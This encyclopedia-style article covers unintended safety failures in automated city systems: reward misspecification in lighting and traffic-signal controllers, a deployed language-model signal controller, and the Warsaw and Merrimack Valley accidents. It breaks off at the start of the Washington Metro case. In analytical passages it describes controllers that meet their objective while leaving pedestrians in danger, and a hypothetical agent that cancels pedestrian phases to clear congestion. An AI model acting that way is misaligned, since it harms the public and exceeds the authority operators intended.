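# Unintended safety failures in AI-controlled city infrastructure

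## Automated city systems and what counts as a breach of safety

Street lights, traffic signals, metros, driverless taxis and electricity networks all depend on automatic controllers. An unintended safety failure happens when one of these systems endangers people without being attacked. Most of the controllers follow rules that engineers wrote, and some have done so for decades. Newer ones are trained on data or in simulation, and by 2025 at least one city had tried a language model on its traffic signals. The accidents investigators understand best come mostly from the older kind of automation. They still offer many lessons about AI, but only by inference, so for each accident it matters whether a learned system was in control, only gave advice, or played no part.

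### The control loop

A street lamp that dims when no one is near shows how all these systems work. A motion sensor on the pole detects movement below. The controller, the part of a system that reads measurements and determines what the equipment does next, uses the sensor's reading to set the brightness. For example, it might set full light for two minutes after any movement and a fifth of full light otherwise. The equipment, here the power supply of the LEDs, carries out that setting. A meter then sends the controller a measurement of how much power the lamp draws, called feedback, which the controller compares with the amount the lamp should draw. Without feedback, the controller would keep sending brightness settings to a burnt-out lamp. Because the lamp is on a network, it can also pass its sensor reading to the next lamp along the street and receive new settings from an office across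 town.

Los Angeles already has much of this hardware. According to the Los Angeles Bureau of Street Lighting's *L.A.’s Smart Lighting Network*, the city has more than 223,000 street lights, and about 37,000 of them carry a "smart node" that lets staff switch, dim and schedule the lamp and see outages remotely over a cellular network. A "fully adaptive" network is still a goal, and the bureau mentions no learned controller. The lamp in the example goes further because a motion sensor, rather than a timetable, sets its brightness.

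The same loop runs in much larger systems:

| System | Sensors measure | Controller decides | Equipment | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street lamp | Movement near the pole | Brightness | LED power supply | Power drawn |
| Traffic signal | Vehicles waiting and approaching | Which movements get green, and for how long | Signal lamps | Queues after the change |
| Metro | Speed and position of the train | How hard to accelerate or brake | Motors and brakes | New speed and position |
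| Power network | Frequency, voltage, current | How much to generate, store or disconnect | Generators, batteries, switches | New frequency and voltage |

The control loops differ greatly in speed. A signal controller can take several seconds over a decision. In a power network, the frequency starts to fall as soon as demand exceeds generation, and some automatic corrections must come within a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to make them by hand. For this reason, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on how to govern AI in critical infrastructure, accept full automation for millisecond load balancing, provided that the design and its safeguards assure safety. At that speed, nobody can notice a wrong decision before it takes effect.

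### Control and protection

A controller is designed to deliver good service. A protection system is separate equipment designed only to override the controller when the infrastructure is about to cross a stated safety limit.

Metros separate control from protection more clearly than most automated city systems. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train between stations and is designed to stop it with the doors in the right place. Automatic train protection (ATP) forces the train to brake before it breaks a speed or separation limit. To do this, ATP repeatedly calculates the distance the train would need to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a guaranteed braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, that distance is 200 metres (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). If the brakes take two seconds to take effect, the train travels another 40 metres. ATP therefore applies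 the brakes once the limit point, such as the rear of the train in front, is 240 metres away, regardless of ATO's commands. Real systems add further margins for wet rails and for error in the measured position.

A railway can tolerate automatic train operation (ATO) that occasionally overshoots a platform, but not automatic train protection (ATP) that gets the distance wrong, so engineers hold ATP to a much stricter standard. "AI drives the train" is therefore less informative than it sounds, because it doesn't specify which system the AI replaces. A learned controller that replaces ATO, with a conventional ATP behind it, can make the service worse without making trains collide. If it replaced ATP, preventing collisions would depend on the learned controller alone.

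Other systems have similar protective layers. A traffic signal cabinet usually contains a monitor that checks the lamp circuits and switches the junction to flashing lights if two conflicting streams of traffic get a green light at once. In a power network, protective relays open a circuit breaker when the current goes too high. The dimming lamp has no such layer unless its designers add one, such as a circuit that keeps the light above a minimum level regardless of the controller's command.

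### Faults, failures and breaches

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, covers operational technology, meaning programmable systems that monitor or move physical equipment. It always uses "safety" to mean physical safety, as in a dam, a chemical plant or automated road traffic. "Security" means the protection of information and information systems.

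Suppose water gets into a streetlight's motion sensor. This is a fault, a defect inside the system, and it can have no effect for weeks if the street stays empty. A failure occurs when the system stops doing what people require of it, in this case when a woman steps onto the crossing below and the light stays dim. The dim light is also a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to injury or damage if nothing intervenes. Even if a driver sees her in the headlights and brakes, this is a safety breach if the city requires full light on an occupied crossing, because a breach is a failure that breaks a safety requirement, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Counting only the breaches that cause injury would miss nearly all of them.

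A system that cannot continue normally should enter its safe state. For a street lamp, that is nearly always full brightness, but if a lorry has knocked the pole over and exposed the wiring, the safe state is off. The safe state depends on the surroundings, so a controller that cannot sense them may choose the wrong state. The fallback is the mode, device or person that takes over when the normal controller cannot act. For the lamp, it might be a simple clock that keeps the light at full brightness from dusk to dawn, and at a junction it might be a police officer.

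Many failures break no safety requirement. A train that waits at a platform for twenty minutes with its doors open makes people late, which is a loss of service. But a loss of service can become a safety breach if it happens in the wrong place or lasts too long.

When the signals at a junction go dark, they create a hazard as well as a delay almost from the first minute, so the fallback has to be quick. Many US states tell drivers to treat a dark signal as a stop sign in every direction, which works tolerably in daylight with light traffic. At night, a driver who doesn't know the junction may not see the dead signal and may assume the road is clear. Only drivers' courtesy now keeps the streams of traffic apart, and pedestrians no longer have a phase that holds the cars back for them.

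A stopped train can gradually become dangerous. If automatic train protection (ATP) loses track of a train's position in a tunnel, it is correct to halt the train there. But after an hour without traction power, the carriages are hot and poorly ventilated. A passenger may faint, and others may force a door and climb down to the track, where the conductor rail may be live and trains may still be running on the next line. People are then in danger even though every device worked as its designers intended. If the tunnel is filling with smoke, halting the train there is wrong from the start. Designers therefore need to know how long a safe state stays safe, and who will get the passengers out before that time is up.

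### The boundary with deliberate attack

A failure is unintended if no attacker helped cause it. This includes failures caused by wear, bad weather, design flaws, software errors and honest mistakes by staff, but excludes those caused by a forged sensor reading, a planted fault in training data or a break-in to a control room. Sharma and Pursiainen instead classify weaknesses by where they originate. "Endogenous" weaknesses, such as worn hardware and software defects, start within the system and can trigger unsafe behaviour without an attacker. "Exogenous" weaknesses come from outside and include both hostile interference and difficult environments, so they can also lead to unintended failures, as when fog blinds a camera.

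The Colonial Pipeline shutdown of 2021 counts as an attack, even though the operators halted the pipeline themselves. According to the trade publication CybersecAsia, ransomware hit the company's office computers, and the operators shut the pipeline down as a precaution while they checked how far the attack had spread. No learned controller was involved.

Unintended safety failures differ from attacks in their cause, but they can do the same damage. A streetlamp that accepts any message from a neighbouring lamp will go dark after a garbled message just as it would after a malicious one, and the same repair prevents both failures.

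### Degrees of automation and authority

"AI-controlled" can mean several things, and traffic signals provide an example of each. With fixed rules, engineers set the green times by hour and day, or add a rule that extends a green while a detector still registers cars. With optimisation, the system calculates its settings from current measurements, using a method that engineers chose. SCOOT and SCATS, two widely used optimisation systems, adjust the length of the signal cycle, each road's share of green time and the timing between neighbouring junctions.

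A learned controller gets its behaviour from training. For traffic signals, the usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out decisions in a simulated road network, receives a higher score when delays shrink, and adjusts itself over many attempts. The resulting decision rule is never written down, so nobody can check it by reading it. A language-model agent instead receives a text description of the junction, writes out some reasoning and names the signal it would turn green. CISA notes that developers usually build randomness into the output of such models, so the same input may produce different decisions, which makes them harder to test. Its voluntary guidance says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

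The sophistication of a system's software is a poor guide to how much authority the system has. Some systems only give advice, which a person can ignore, some act once a person has approved, and others act alone. For example, a simple timer in a street lamp acts alone every evening, while a sophisticated model may need a person's approval before it does anything.

Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four modes of human oversight, which help divide the last of these degrees more finely. A system that acts alone may have no one watching it, or it may have a supervisor "on the loop" who can interrupt it. With a human "in the loop", the system cannot proceed without that person's approval. With a "human in command", people set the goals and limits within which everything else happens. A supervisor on the loop protects the public only if there is time to notice the error and step in. CISA similarly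 urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it.

### Where learned systems act alone

Very few deployments of AI-controlled traffic signals have been documented so far. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2024), who develop such controllers at Tsinghua University, wrote that none of the reinforcement-learning methods had been deployed in the real world. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) called field deployment rare, but reported that they had deployed a fairly small language model, with three billion parameters, at ten junctions in a Chinese city they do not name.

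Zou and colleagues write in their abstract that their model, Traffic-R1, "now manages signals affecting over 55,000 drivers daily", but it mostly does not act alone. They explain in an appendix that regulation and safety rules make direct online control of public signals infeasible. For routine traffic, a separate program uses the past 30 days of data to forecast the next day, Traffic-R1 drafts a signal plan from the forecast, and experts at the traffic authority review the plan before it goes live. During incidents, the model can adjust signals at once "under expert supervision". This is the most safety-relevant part of the deployment and the part they describe most vaguely. They do not say whether an expert has to confirm each change, which would be action with approval, or only watches, which would be something close to action alone.

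Their trial compared the model with manual control by operators in alternating weeks, for six weeks, during weekday evening peaks. Under Traffic-R1, the average queue was 9.3 per cent shorter, the longest queue was 4.4 per cent shorter, and daily staff time fell by about three quarters. These are the developers' own figures from a single district, and they cover only queues and working hours. Zou and colleagues did not report near misses, red-light running or pedestrian waiting times, so the trial cannot show whether the junctions became safer or more dangerous. They also concede that they could not study in detail how the model's hallucinations (plausible but false output) might affect stability on a large scale.

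The task's design is somewhat reassuring because the model can only choose from a list of signal phases, each of which by definition lets only non-conflicting streams of traffic go. A bad choice therefore makes a queue longer but does not send two streams into each other. The choice does matter during unusual incidents, such as a crash in one lane or a school bus loading children. On 200 written descriptions of such incidents, the model's choice matched the traffic managers' in 85 per cent of cases. The disagreement in the remaining cases is a decent argument for keeping the experts.

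Work published in 2026 is still mostly at the stage before deployment. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) reports that, in a computer model of Sheppard Avenue, a learned controller cut the total time vehicles spent in the network by up to 19 per cent compared with the city's own signal plan. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption*, another learned controller, designed to help a road network recover from disruption, would need to be calibrated with local data, comply with signal-safety limits and be validated with human oversight before street use.

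Other city systems vary in how much they do without human approval. Some only advise, like SMART, the US Federal Aviation Administration's flight-scheduling tool. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* reports that staff review SMART's recommendations and may decline them. Driverless metros act alone and have carried passengers since the 1980s, but they use conventional automation rather than machine learning. Driverless taxis are a clear example of a learned system that acts alone on city streets, because they steer and brake without anyone's approval.

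It is harder to judge how widely power networks use AI. CISA describes local controllers that run small pre-trained models for jobs such as load balancing and keeping equipment in a known safe state. It lists established and potential uses together and names no sites, so the list is evidence that engineers can do this but only weak evidence of how many have. CISA places predictive models mainly in a plant's operational layers and language models mainly in the business layers above them.

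### Two warnings

On 12 February 2026 the consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. The scenario involves no attacker. Gartner analyst Wam Voster expects the cause to be something like a well-meaning engineer, a faulty update script or a misplaced decimal point. In Gartner's example, a predictive model for a power network misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and disconnects whole regions to protect the grid. This is technically plausible. A safety response to a nonexistent danger would cause a loss of service, which after a few hours without electricity would become a safety breach in thousands of places at once. Gartner recommends an override mode for authorised operators, realistic testing of changes on a digital copy of the system, and live monitoring with a way to undo changes.

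Gartner's claim is much weaker as a forecast. CybersecAsia objected that it came in a press release rather than a study with a disclosed method, and that marketing departments readily amplify such claims. Gartner offers clients a fuller report, but the public statement gives no probability and doesn't explain how Gartner arrived at 2028. It also doesn't define how large or long an outage must be to count as a shutdown, so two reasonable people could disagree in 2029 about whether the forecast came true. Gartner also asserts that modern power networks rely on AI for real-time balancing, but names no operator that does.

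CybersecAsia's other objection, that poor governance matters more than AI, is weaker than it looks. The people it quotes run security companies and have products to sell. A misplaced decimal that nobody checks is already a governance failure, so the remaining dispute is whether AI makes such a slip worse. Voster answers that even developers cannot always predict how a small configuration change will alter a complex model's behaviour. That is a fair reason for concern, but it does not show when a failure will happen.

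In *Load-Bearing*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats that they are still struggling with. AI and infrastructure also depend on each other, since AI needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications to operate. The authors want remedies now, before reversing course becomes too expensive.

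Their claim is easier to accept than Gartner's because it doesn't depend on a particular disaster happening by a particular year. It is also less precise. When they write that AI is "becoming essential to managing our energy grid", the phrase covers both a demand forecast on an operator's screen and a controller that opens breakers unasked, which are very different for safety. Their sharpest prediction is that people will have fewer opportunities to intervene in real time as AI gradually replaces human labour. The Chinese traffic trial is a small example. Experts there still approve the routine plans, but daily staff time has fallen from more than two hours to a little over half an hour.

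## Objectives and requirements that leave out a safety condition

A controller can work as specified and still put people in danger if its specification leaves out a safety condition. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident handbook *What Went Wrong?*, describes an alarm on a water supply that was also meant for firefighting. If the pressure fell, the alarm sounded and staff brought in another supply. Then someone shut off the water by mistake, leaving none for firefighting, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent. No equipment had broken, but the designers had installed a device that measured pressure when they wanted to know whether water was available.

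Such omissions were the most common origin of the 34 control-system incidents that Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed for *Out of control* (2003). HSE classified the incidents by the phase of the system's life in which the main cause arose. The shares come from FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, and the counts in the last column are calculated from them.

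| Phase in which the main cause arose | Share | Incidents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

People often read slightly too much into these figures. Thirty-four incidents is a small sample, and after an accident it is easy to say that somebody should have specified whatever was missing. The analysis also dates from the first edition in 1995, so it covers conventional automation and isn't direct evidence about learned controllers. HSE maintains that its lessons still hold. The one about specification probably does, because the designers of a learned controller still have to specify what it should do. They do this through the reward, the score that the controller learns to increase.

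### A lamp that never brightens

Suppose a street lamp over a pedestrian crossing draws 100 watts at full light and 20 watts when dimmed. Someone is on the crossing in 0.5 per cent of one-minute intervals, but the lamp's sensor covers only the road, so the controller cannot detect them. If the designers reward the controller only for saving energy, its best policy is to keep the lamp at 20 watts all night. In a ten-hour night of 600 intervals, someone is then on a dim crossing in about three of them, or more than a thousand a year. The controller fully meets its objective, but if the city requires full light on an occupied crossing, each of those intervals is a safety breach.

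The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty, P, for every interval with a pedestrian on a dim crossing. P has to be in the same unit as the energy, the watt-interval, which is one watt drawn for one interval. The average cost per interval is then:

- always dim: 20 + 0.005 × P
- always at full light: 100

The two are equal when 0.005 × P = 80, so P = 16,000. Below that value the controller should always dim, and above it never dim. Switching at random between the two settings gives a result in between, so it never beats the better one. No value of P makes this lamp brighten for pedestrians and dim for an empty street, because it lacks the information to do so.

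With one-minute intervals, a penalty of 16,000 equals only 0.27 kilowatt-hours, or about eight cents of electricity at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a designer chose 10,000 because it looked large, they would be pricing a minute on a dark crossing at five cents, and the lamp would never brighten.

The calculation changes if a sensor covers the crossing. If the controller estimates the probability of a pedestrian as p, it should brighten the lamp whenever p × P is more than 80. With a perfect sensor, p is either 0 or 1, so any penalty above 80 is enough. The lamp then draws 20.4 watts on average, so lighting the crossing for every pedestrian adds less than half a watt. A penalty that works well with a good sensor may be far too small for a poor one, and a sensor that misses people creates other dangers. If nobody considered pedestrians when setting the objective, P is zero and even a perfect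 sensor does not help.

*Smart City Street Lighting System Quality and Control Issues* (Avotins, Adrian and colleagues, 2021) describes a real pilot system of this kind in Riga, in which movement switches lamps from a preset minimum to a preset maximum. One triggered sensor can raise the three or five lamps ahead, enough to light 100 to 160 metres of road. The system is conventional automation and does not learn. European standards set how much light a road needs based on factors such as its speed limit and traffic, and Avotins and colleagues concede that dimmed lamps may fall short of the required class. They also write that, for a city, budget issues "will always prevail over the safety". If they are right, many cities already use a value of P without having written it down.

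### Limits on an average

Choosing P means putting a price on a person's safety, which most people would rather not do. Safe reinforcement learning, the branch of the field that deals with safety conditions, offers another formulation. It keeps the safety condition out of the reward and states it as a separate limit:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the total reward the controller collects, C is the total of a separate safety cost, and d is the highest safety cost the designers will accept. E is the expected value, the average over many runs. A common way to train such a controller is to turn the limit back into a penalty and let the training program find its size, P, so the designers have to choose d but don't have to guess P. The program raises P while the average cost is above d and lowers it, but never below zero, while the average cost is below d.

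For the lamp, the reward is the energy saved, and the limit is that a pedestrian may be on a dim crossing in at most 0.5 per cent of intervals. Pedestrians are present in only 0.5 per cent of intervals, so a lamp that never brightens still meets the limit. It also uses the least energy, so the best controller under this limit leaves every pedestrian in the dim.

Tightening the limit to 0.1 per cent helps less than it should. Without a sensor on the crossing, the lamp must stay bright 80 per cent of the time, using 84 watts on average. With a perfect sensor, it could light the crossing for everyone using an average of 20.4 watts, but strict optimisation would still leave one pedestrian in five in dim light, because the limit permits this and it saves 0.08 watts. If the controller can predict when people cross, it may meet the limit by keeping the lamp bright in the busy early evening and dim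 when someone walks home at three in the morning.

Part of the trouble is that the limit is averaged over all intervals, including those when the crossing is empty. If the designers counted only occupied intervals, a limit of 0.5 per cent would allow a dim crossing in one occupied interval out of 200. That would be a great improvement, but the limit would still be an average. Averages suit harms that build up gradually and that everyone shares, such as wear on a switch, but a pedestrian on a dim crossing isn't protected by the light other people had. Protecting each person requires full light whenever someone is on the crossing. Training on averages cannot guarantee this, so engineers usually enforce such hard limits with equipment outside the controller.

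### How much harm dim streets do

A sensible value for P or d depends on how dangerous a dim street is. The main British evidence comes from LANTERNS, a project that studied councils in England and Wales as they cut street lighting to save money and carbon. Steinbach, Perkins and colleagues used police records from 62 local authorities in *The effect of reduced street lighting on road casualties and crime*. They tracked night-time collisions on the affected roads from 2000 to 2013. According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's release *Switching off street lights at night does not increase car crashes* (2015), they compared these with daytime collisions, which helps to separate the effect of lighting from a general improvement in road safety. They found no evidence that any of the four lighting changes altered the number of collisions at night.

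They had only four years of crime data, from 2010 to 2013. The table combines their estimates with counts from *Reducing street lighting doesn't lead to more road traffic accidents or crime*, a summary by NIHR, the public body that funded the work. A rate ratio of 1 means no change in crime.

| Change to lighting | Authorities | Night-time collisions on such roads | Crime rate ratio (95% interval) |
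|---|---|---|---|
| Off all night | 5 | 1,202 | 0.11 (0.01 to 2.75) |
| Off for part of the night | 30 | 5,670 | 0.96 (0.86 to 1.06) |
| Dimmed | 40 | 11,634 | 0.84 (0.70 to 1.02) |
| White light | 52 | 12,423 | 0.89 (0.77 to 1.03) |

The figures for dimming are fairly reassuring. The crime figure for switching lights off all night is nearly useless because its interval runs from an almost total drop in crime to a near tripling. LSHTM also mentions some evidence that robbery rose where lights went off for part of the night, and that violence fell where councils dimmed them.

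The overall result warrants caution, and Kevin McConway, commenting for the Science Media Centre, called the findings "not a blank cheque" for more dimming. Only 62 of 174 authorities supplied usable data, and *Does darkness increase the risk of certain types of crime?* points out that councils may have been readier to share data if they did not expect unfavourable results. The crime records also lacked the time of day. NIHR adds that frightened people may avoid dark streets, which would keep the number of victims down without making the streets safer for those who still use them. Its summary also says the study made no before-and-after comparison on individual roads, which seems to conflict with the researchers' own account of changes over time on affected roads.

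Harm can also move to neighbouring streets. In *Absence of street lighting may prevent vehicle crime*, Tompson, Steinbach and colleagues found that night-time thefts from vehicles fell by 44 per cent, relative to daytime, on streets where the lights went off at midnight, but rose by 55 per cent on adjacent streets that stayed lit. Thieves may prefer streets with enough light to see what they are stealing. If a lighting controller were scored only on thefts in the streets it darkened, this result would count as a success.

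Other research suggests that lighting does affect crime in some places. *Reducing Crime Through Environmental Design* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that randomly assigned temporary street lights to public housing developments in New York. Serious outdoor crime at night fell by at least 36 per cent. Only about 11 per cent of the serious crimes studied happen outdoors at night, so NBER's *Bright Lights, Fewer Serious Crimes in New York City Projects* puts the overall fall at about 4 per cent. This doesn't really contradict LANTERNS, since adding strong lights to a housing estate is a different change from reducing the lighting on an ordinary road. In Leeds, officials had promised that nearly 80,000 new white lamps would cut night-time crime by 20 per cent, but Inside Lighting's *Streetlight Study Debunks a Popular Claim* (2025) reports that researchers found no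 such reduction.

The evidence on crashes is mostly observational. *Street lighting*, by the British accident-prevention charity RoSPA, reports that 4.9 per cent of collisions on unlit rural roads were fatal, compared with 3.1 per cent on lit ones. Lit and unlit rural roads also differ in other ways, probably including speed. *The Impact of Streetlight Placement on Trends and Disparities* found that areas with more street lights had a slightly smaller share of their pedestrian crashes at night. But crashes fell faster in those areas by day as well, which street lights can't explain.

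The US Department of Energy considers it feasible to cut the amount of light at night by 80 to 90 per cent while still serving the lighting's purpose, partly by dimming lamps late at night. That may well be right on many streets. In LANTERNS, however, the councils used timetables and centrally managed dimming, and people chose the streets. A learned controller that chose streets only to save energy could pick quite different ones. A few crossings could also become much more dangerous without this showing in an average over 62 authorities, so the average cannot be used to determine the right P for any one crossing.

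### Whose waiting time counts

Traffic signal control has the same problem, with a single reward covering more people whose interests compete. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI in city management, describes the usual aim of learned signal control as minimising vehicle delays and queue lengths. These measures leave out pedestrians. If the reward contains only these two quantities, every second of the walk signal lowers it with no offsetting gain, so a controller that is free to skip the pedestrian phase will learn to skip it.

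A signal plan that reduces the average wait can also make some drivers wait much longer. At a hypothetical junction, 950 vehicles an hour arrive on the main road and 50 on a side road. Under the old plan, the average wait is 20 seconds on the main road and 30 on the side road, or 20.5 seconds overall. A new plan cuts the main-road wait to 10 seconds and raises the side-road wait to 150. The overall average falls by 17 per cent, to 17 seconds, while drivers on the side road wait five times as long. This becomes a safety problem when some of them decide the signal is broken and drive through the red light, and pedestrians tend to lose patience sooner than drivers.

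One remedy is to penalise the square of each wait, so that long waits count for much more than short ones. If everyone on a road waits for that road's average time, the old plan's total penalty is 425,000 and the new plan's is 1,220,000, so the system would choose the old plan. But enough traffic on the main road can still outweigh long waits on the side road. With more than 3,600 vehicles an hour on the main road, the new plan would have the lower penalty, and drivers on the side road would still wait 150 seconds. Capping the longest wait at 90 seconds would rule out the new plan however busy the main road gets. The cap has to cover pedestrians too, and the junction needs some way to detect them.

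The Traffic-R1 trial measured queue lengths, which can easily fail to show that some road users are waiting too long. Two cars that have waited four minutes still make a very short queue, so even the longest queue is a poor check on fairness. The longest individual waits, for both pedestrians and drivers, would reveal neglected road users.

Other city services could have the same gap. Han and colleagues mention a learned system that operates valves and hydrants in a water network to isolate pollution, and they describe its aim as minimising the spread of the contaminant and the concentration left behind. An objective with only those two parts would give no weight to keeping water available for a hospital or a fire engine. The full design may account for this need, but it would have to do so in the objective or in a limit on which valves the system may close.

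### Tasks without limits on authority

A language-model agent usually gets its task as a sentence, which makes it even easier to leave something out. Han and colleagues describe agents that reach city systems through software interfaces and can issue commands, such as switching traffic signals. Suppose an operator tells one to clear the congestion around a stadium before kick-off. The agent could lengthen the green lights on the main approach, which is presumably what the operator meant. If its access allows, it could also cancel the pedestrian phases or send traffic past a school, both of which would help with the task as worded.

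Language models are arguably less prone to this than older learned controllers. A reinforcement-learning controller is trained only to maximise its reward, whereas a language model has been trained on a lot of text about pedestrians and schools and may take them into account without being told to. Han and colleagues report that language-model agents generalise better and that reinforcement-learning agents have limited robustness to unexpected events. But the possibility that a model will consider pedestrians unprompted is a weak basis for safety. The field is also young, so the stadium example is inferred from how these agents work, not drawn from a recorded accident.

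Operators need to specify an agent's task and its authority separately. Traffic-R1 could choose only from a fixed list of conflict-free phases, however badly anyone worded the task. An agent with an administrator's password has no such limit. For the stadium job, the operator could let the agent change green times within a set range at six named junctions until kick-off, and require a person's approval for anything else. Most of the safety comes from these limits, which the instruction "clear the congestion" leaves out.

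### Warsaw, 1993

A well-documented example of this kind of failure comes from aviation. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died. Engineers had written the rules that controlled the braking, and no learned system was involved.

An airliner slows down on the runway using spoilers, reverse thrust and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels on top of the wings that destroy lift, so that the aircraft's weight presses on its wheels. Using spoilers or reverse thrust at the wrong moment in the air could be disastrous, so the A320's designers made both depend on evidence that the aircraft was on the ground. The spoilers needed either a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each main landing gear or wheels turning at a speed equivalent to 72 knots. Reverse thrust needed that load on both gears. The crew could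 not override these conditions.

The pilots had heard a warning of sudden changes in the wind and approached faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They touched down on the right wheels first, with that wing held low against an expected crosswind. Leyman (1996) calculated in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes. That left only 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, and compressing both landing gears took 12.6. The tyres were also skimming over standing water instead of gripping the runway, so the wheels did not spin fast enough to meet the other condition.

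The aircraft therefore needed the spoilers to press its wheels onto the runway, but the spoilers would not open until the wheels were already pressed down. Nine seconds passed before the left landing gear took enough weight, and by then the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. According to the University of Bielefeld's *Warsaw A320*, the wheel brakes became effective only 13 seconds after touchdown. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire.

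The braking logic met its specification. Its designers had used weight and wheel speed to indicate that the aircraft was on the ground, just as the fire-water alarm's designers had used pressure to indicate that water was available. Both substitutes worked nearly all the time.

The logic's share of the blame is less clear. Leyman, who had been responsible for A320 landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, estimated that different logic alone would have cut the landing distance to 2,745 metres, just under the 2,830 metres he took as available. But he estimated 2,225 metres with the original logic if the crew had kept to the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual and landed with the wings level. If the tyres had not aquaplaned, he estimated about 2,350 metres. He concluded that singling out one cause was not useful.

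Leyman's most useful finding for designers is that Lufthansa's manual left a smaller safety margin than Airbus's. He calculated that the logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots in such winds, leaving a margin of 8, but Lufthansa's allowed 20, leaving only 3. At 50 feet the aircraft was 29 knots too fast. Leyman understood from informal contacts that Lufthansa then recommended using less flap in extreme weather, which reduces lift near the ground, and that Airbus introduced new logic to remove part of the lift immediately on touchdown.

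## Wrong measurements and unfamiliar conditions

The Warsaw aircraft's sensors measured weight and wheel speed correctly, but the designers had drawn the wrong conclusion from those measurements. In other accidents, the measurement itself is wrong. Feedback then does harm because the controller keeps correcting an error that doesn't exist, and no correction removes the apparent error.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a gas regulator, the valve that keeps the pressure in a street main near a target. Say the target is 12 inches of water column, a unit that gas engineers use for low pressures (12 inches is about half a pound per square inch). A simple rule adjusts the valve's opening, u, at regular intervals:

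u(next) = u + K(target − reading)

K sets how far the valve moves for each inch of error, here 1 percentage point. When people start cooking dinner and the pressure drops to 10 inches, the rule opens the valve by 2 points. The pressure recovers a little, so the next correction is smaller, and the valve stops moving once the reading is back at 12.

Now suppose the pressure reading sticks at zero while the valve is 40 per cent open. The rule adds 12 points at every step, so the valve is fully open after five steps, and the true pressure rises throughout. If K is reduced to 0.1, the valve still opens fully, but it takes 50 steps.

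Smaller errors do less damage but are harder to notice. If the sensor always reads 3 inches low, the valve settles when the reading is 12 inches and the true pressure is 15. If the reading sticks at 12, the controller does nothing, whatever the true pressure in the pipe.

### Merrimack Valley, 2018

On 13 September 2018, a gas company in Massachusetts sent high-pressure gas into people's homes in almost exactly this way. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport and pipeline accidents, describes what happened in *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019). One person, an 18-year-old sitting in a car, died when a house exploded and its chimney fell on him. Ambulances took 22 people to hospital. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings and destroyed at least five homes.

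Columbia Gas of Massachusetts fed the area through 14 regulator stations, which cut the pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to about half a pound. Each station had two regulators in series, one to control the pressure and one as a backup. Each regulator had a sensing line, a small pipe that carried the pressure in the main back to the regulator.

The company was replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one. Shortly before 4 p.m., a crew closed off the iron main and cut its last connection. The sensing lines of the Winthrop Avenue station, half a mile to the south, were still attached to the iron main. As the pressure there fell, the station's two regulators opened to restore it. Their gas now went only into the plastic main, so the pressure reading never recovered and the regulators opened fully.

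Monitoring equipment recorded the pressure rise at 3:57 p.m. The first high-pressure alarm reached a control room in Columbus, Ohio, at 4:04. The operator phoned a technician two minutes later but could not work the valves remotely. At 4:30 a technician at Winthrop Avenue heard the rush of gas and shut off the two regulators. At 5:19 a gauge in one house still showed 2.5 pounds per square inch, about five times the normal pressure.

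The regulators were conventional equipment, and no learned system was involved. They worked as designed when the NTSB tested them afterwards. The pressure measurement was probably accurate too, but it came from a pipe that no longer supplied anyone, so a better sensor would not have helped. The backup regulator did not help either, because it took its reading from the same pipe.

In a 2015 notice, the company had warned that a regulator cut off from its sensing line would open further and might cause a catastrophe. But the notice covered digging within 25 feet of a station, and this crew was working more than 2,000 feet away. In 2016 a construction leader wrote in an email that the sensing lines would have to be moved. The city then delayed the work for a year and a half, most of the project staff changed, and nobody drew up a plan to move the lines. The NTSB blamed weak engineering management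 and noted a nearly identical accident in El Paso, Texas, in 1977. It asked the federal regulator to require protection that no single mistake or broken part could defeat.

### Washington, 2009

Protection systems also depend on measurements, and in Washington a false measurement defeated automatic train protection (ATP). On 22 June 2009, a Metro train under automatic operation hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the crash killed nine people, including the operator of the moving train, and sent 52 to hospital. The system was conventional automation from the 1970s.

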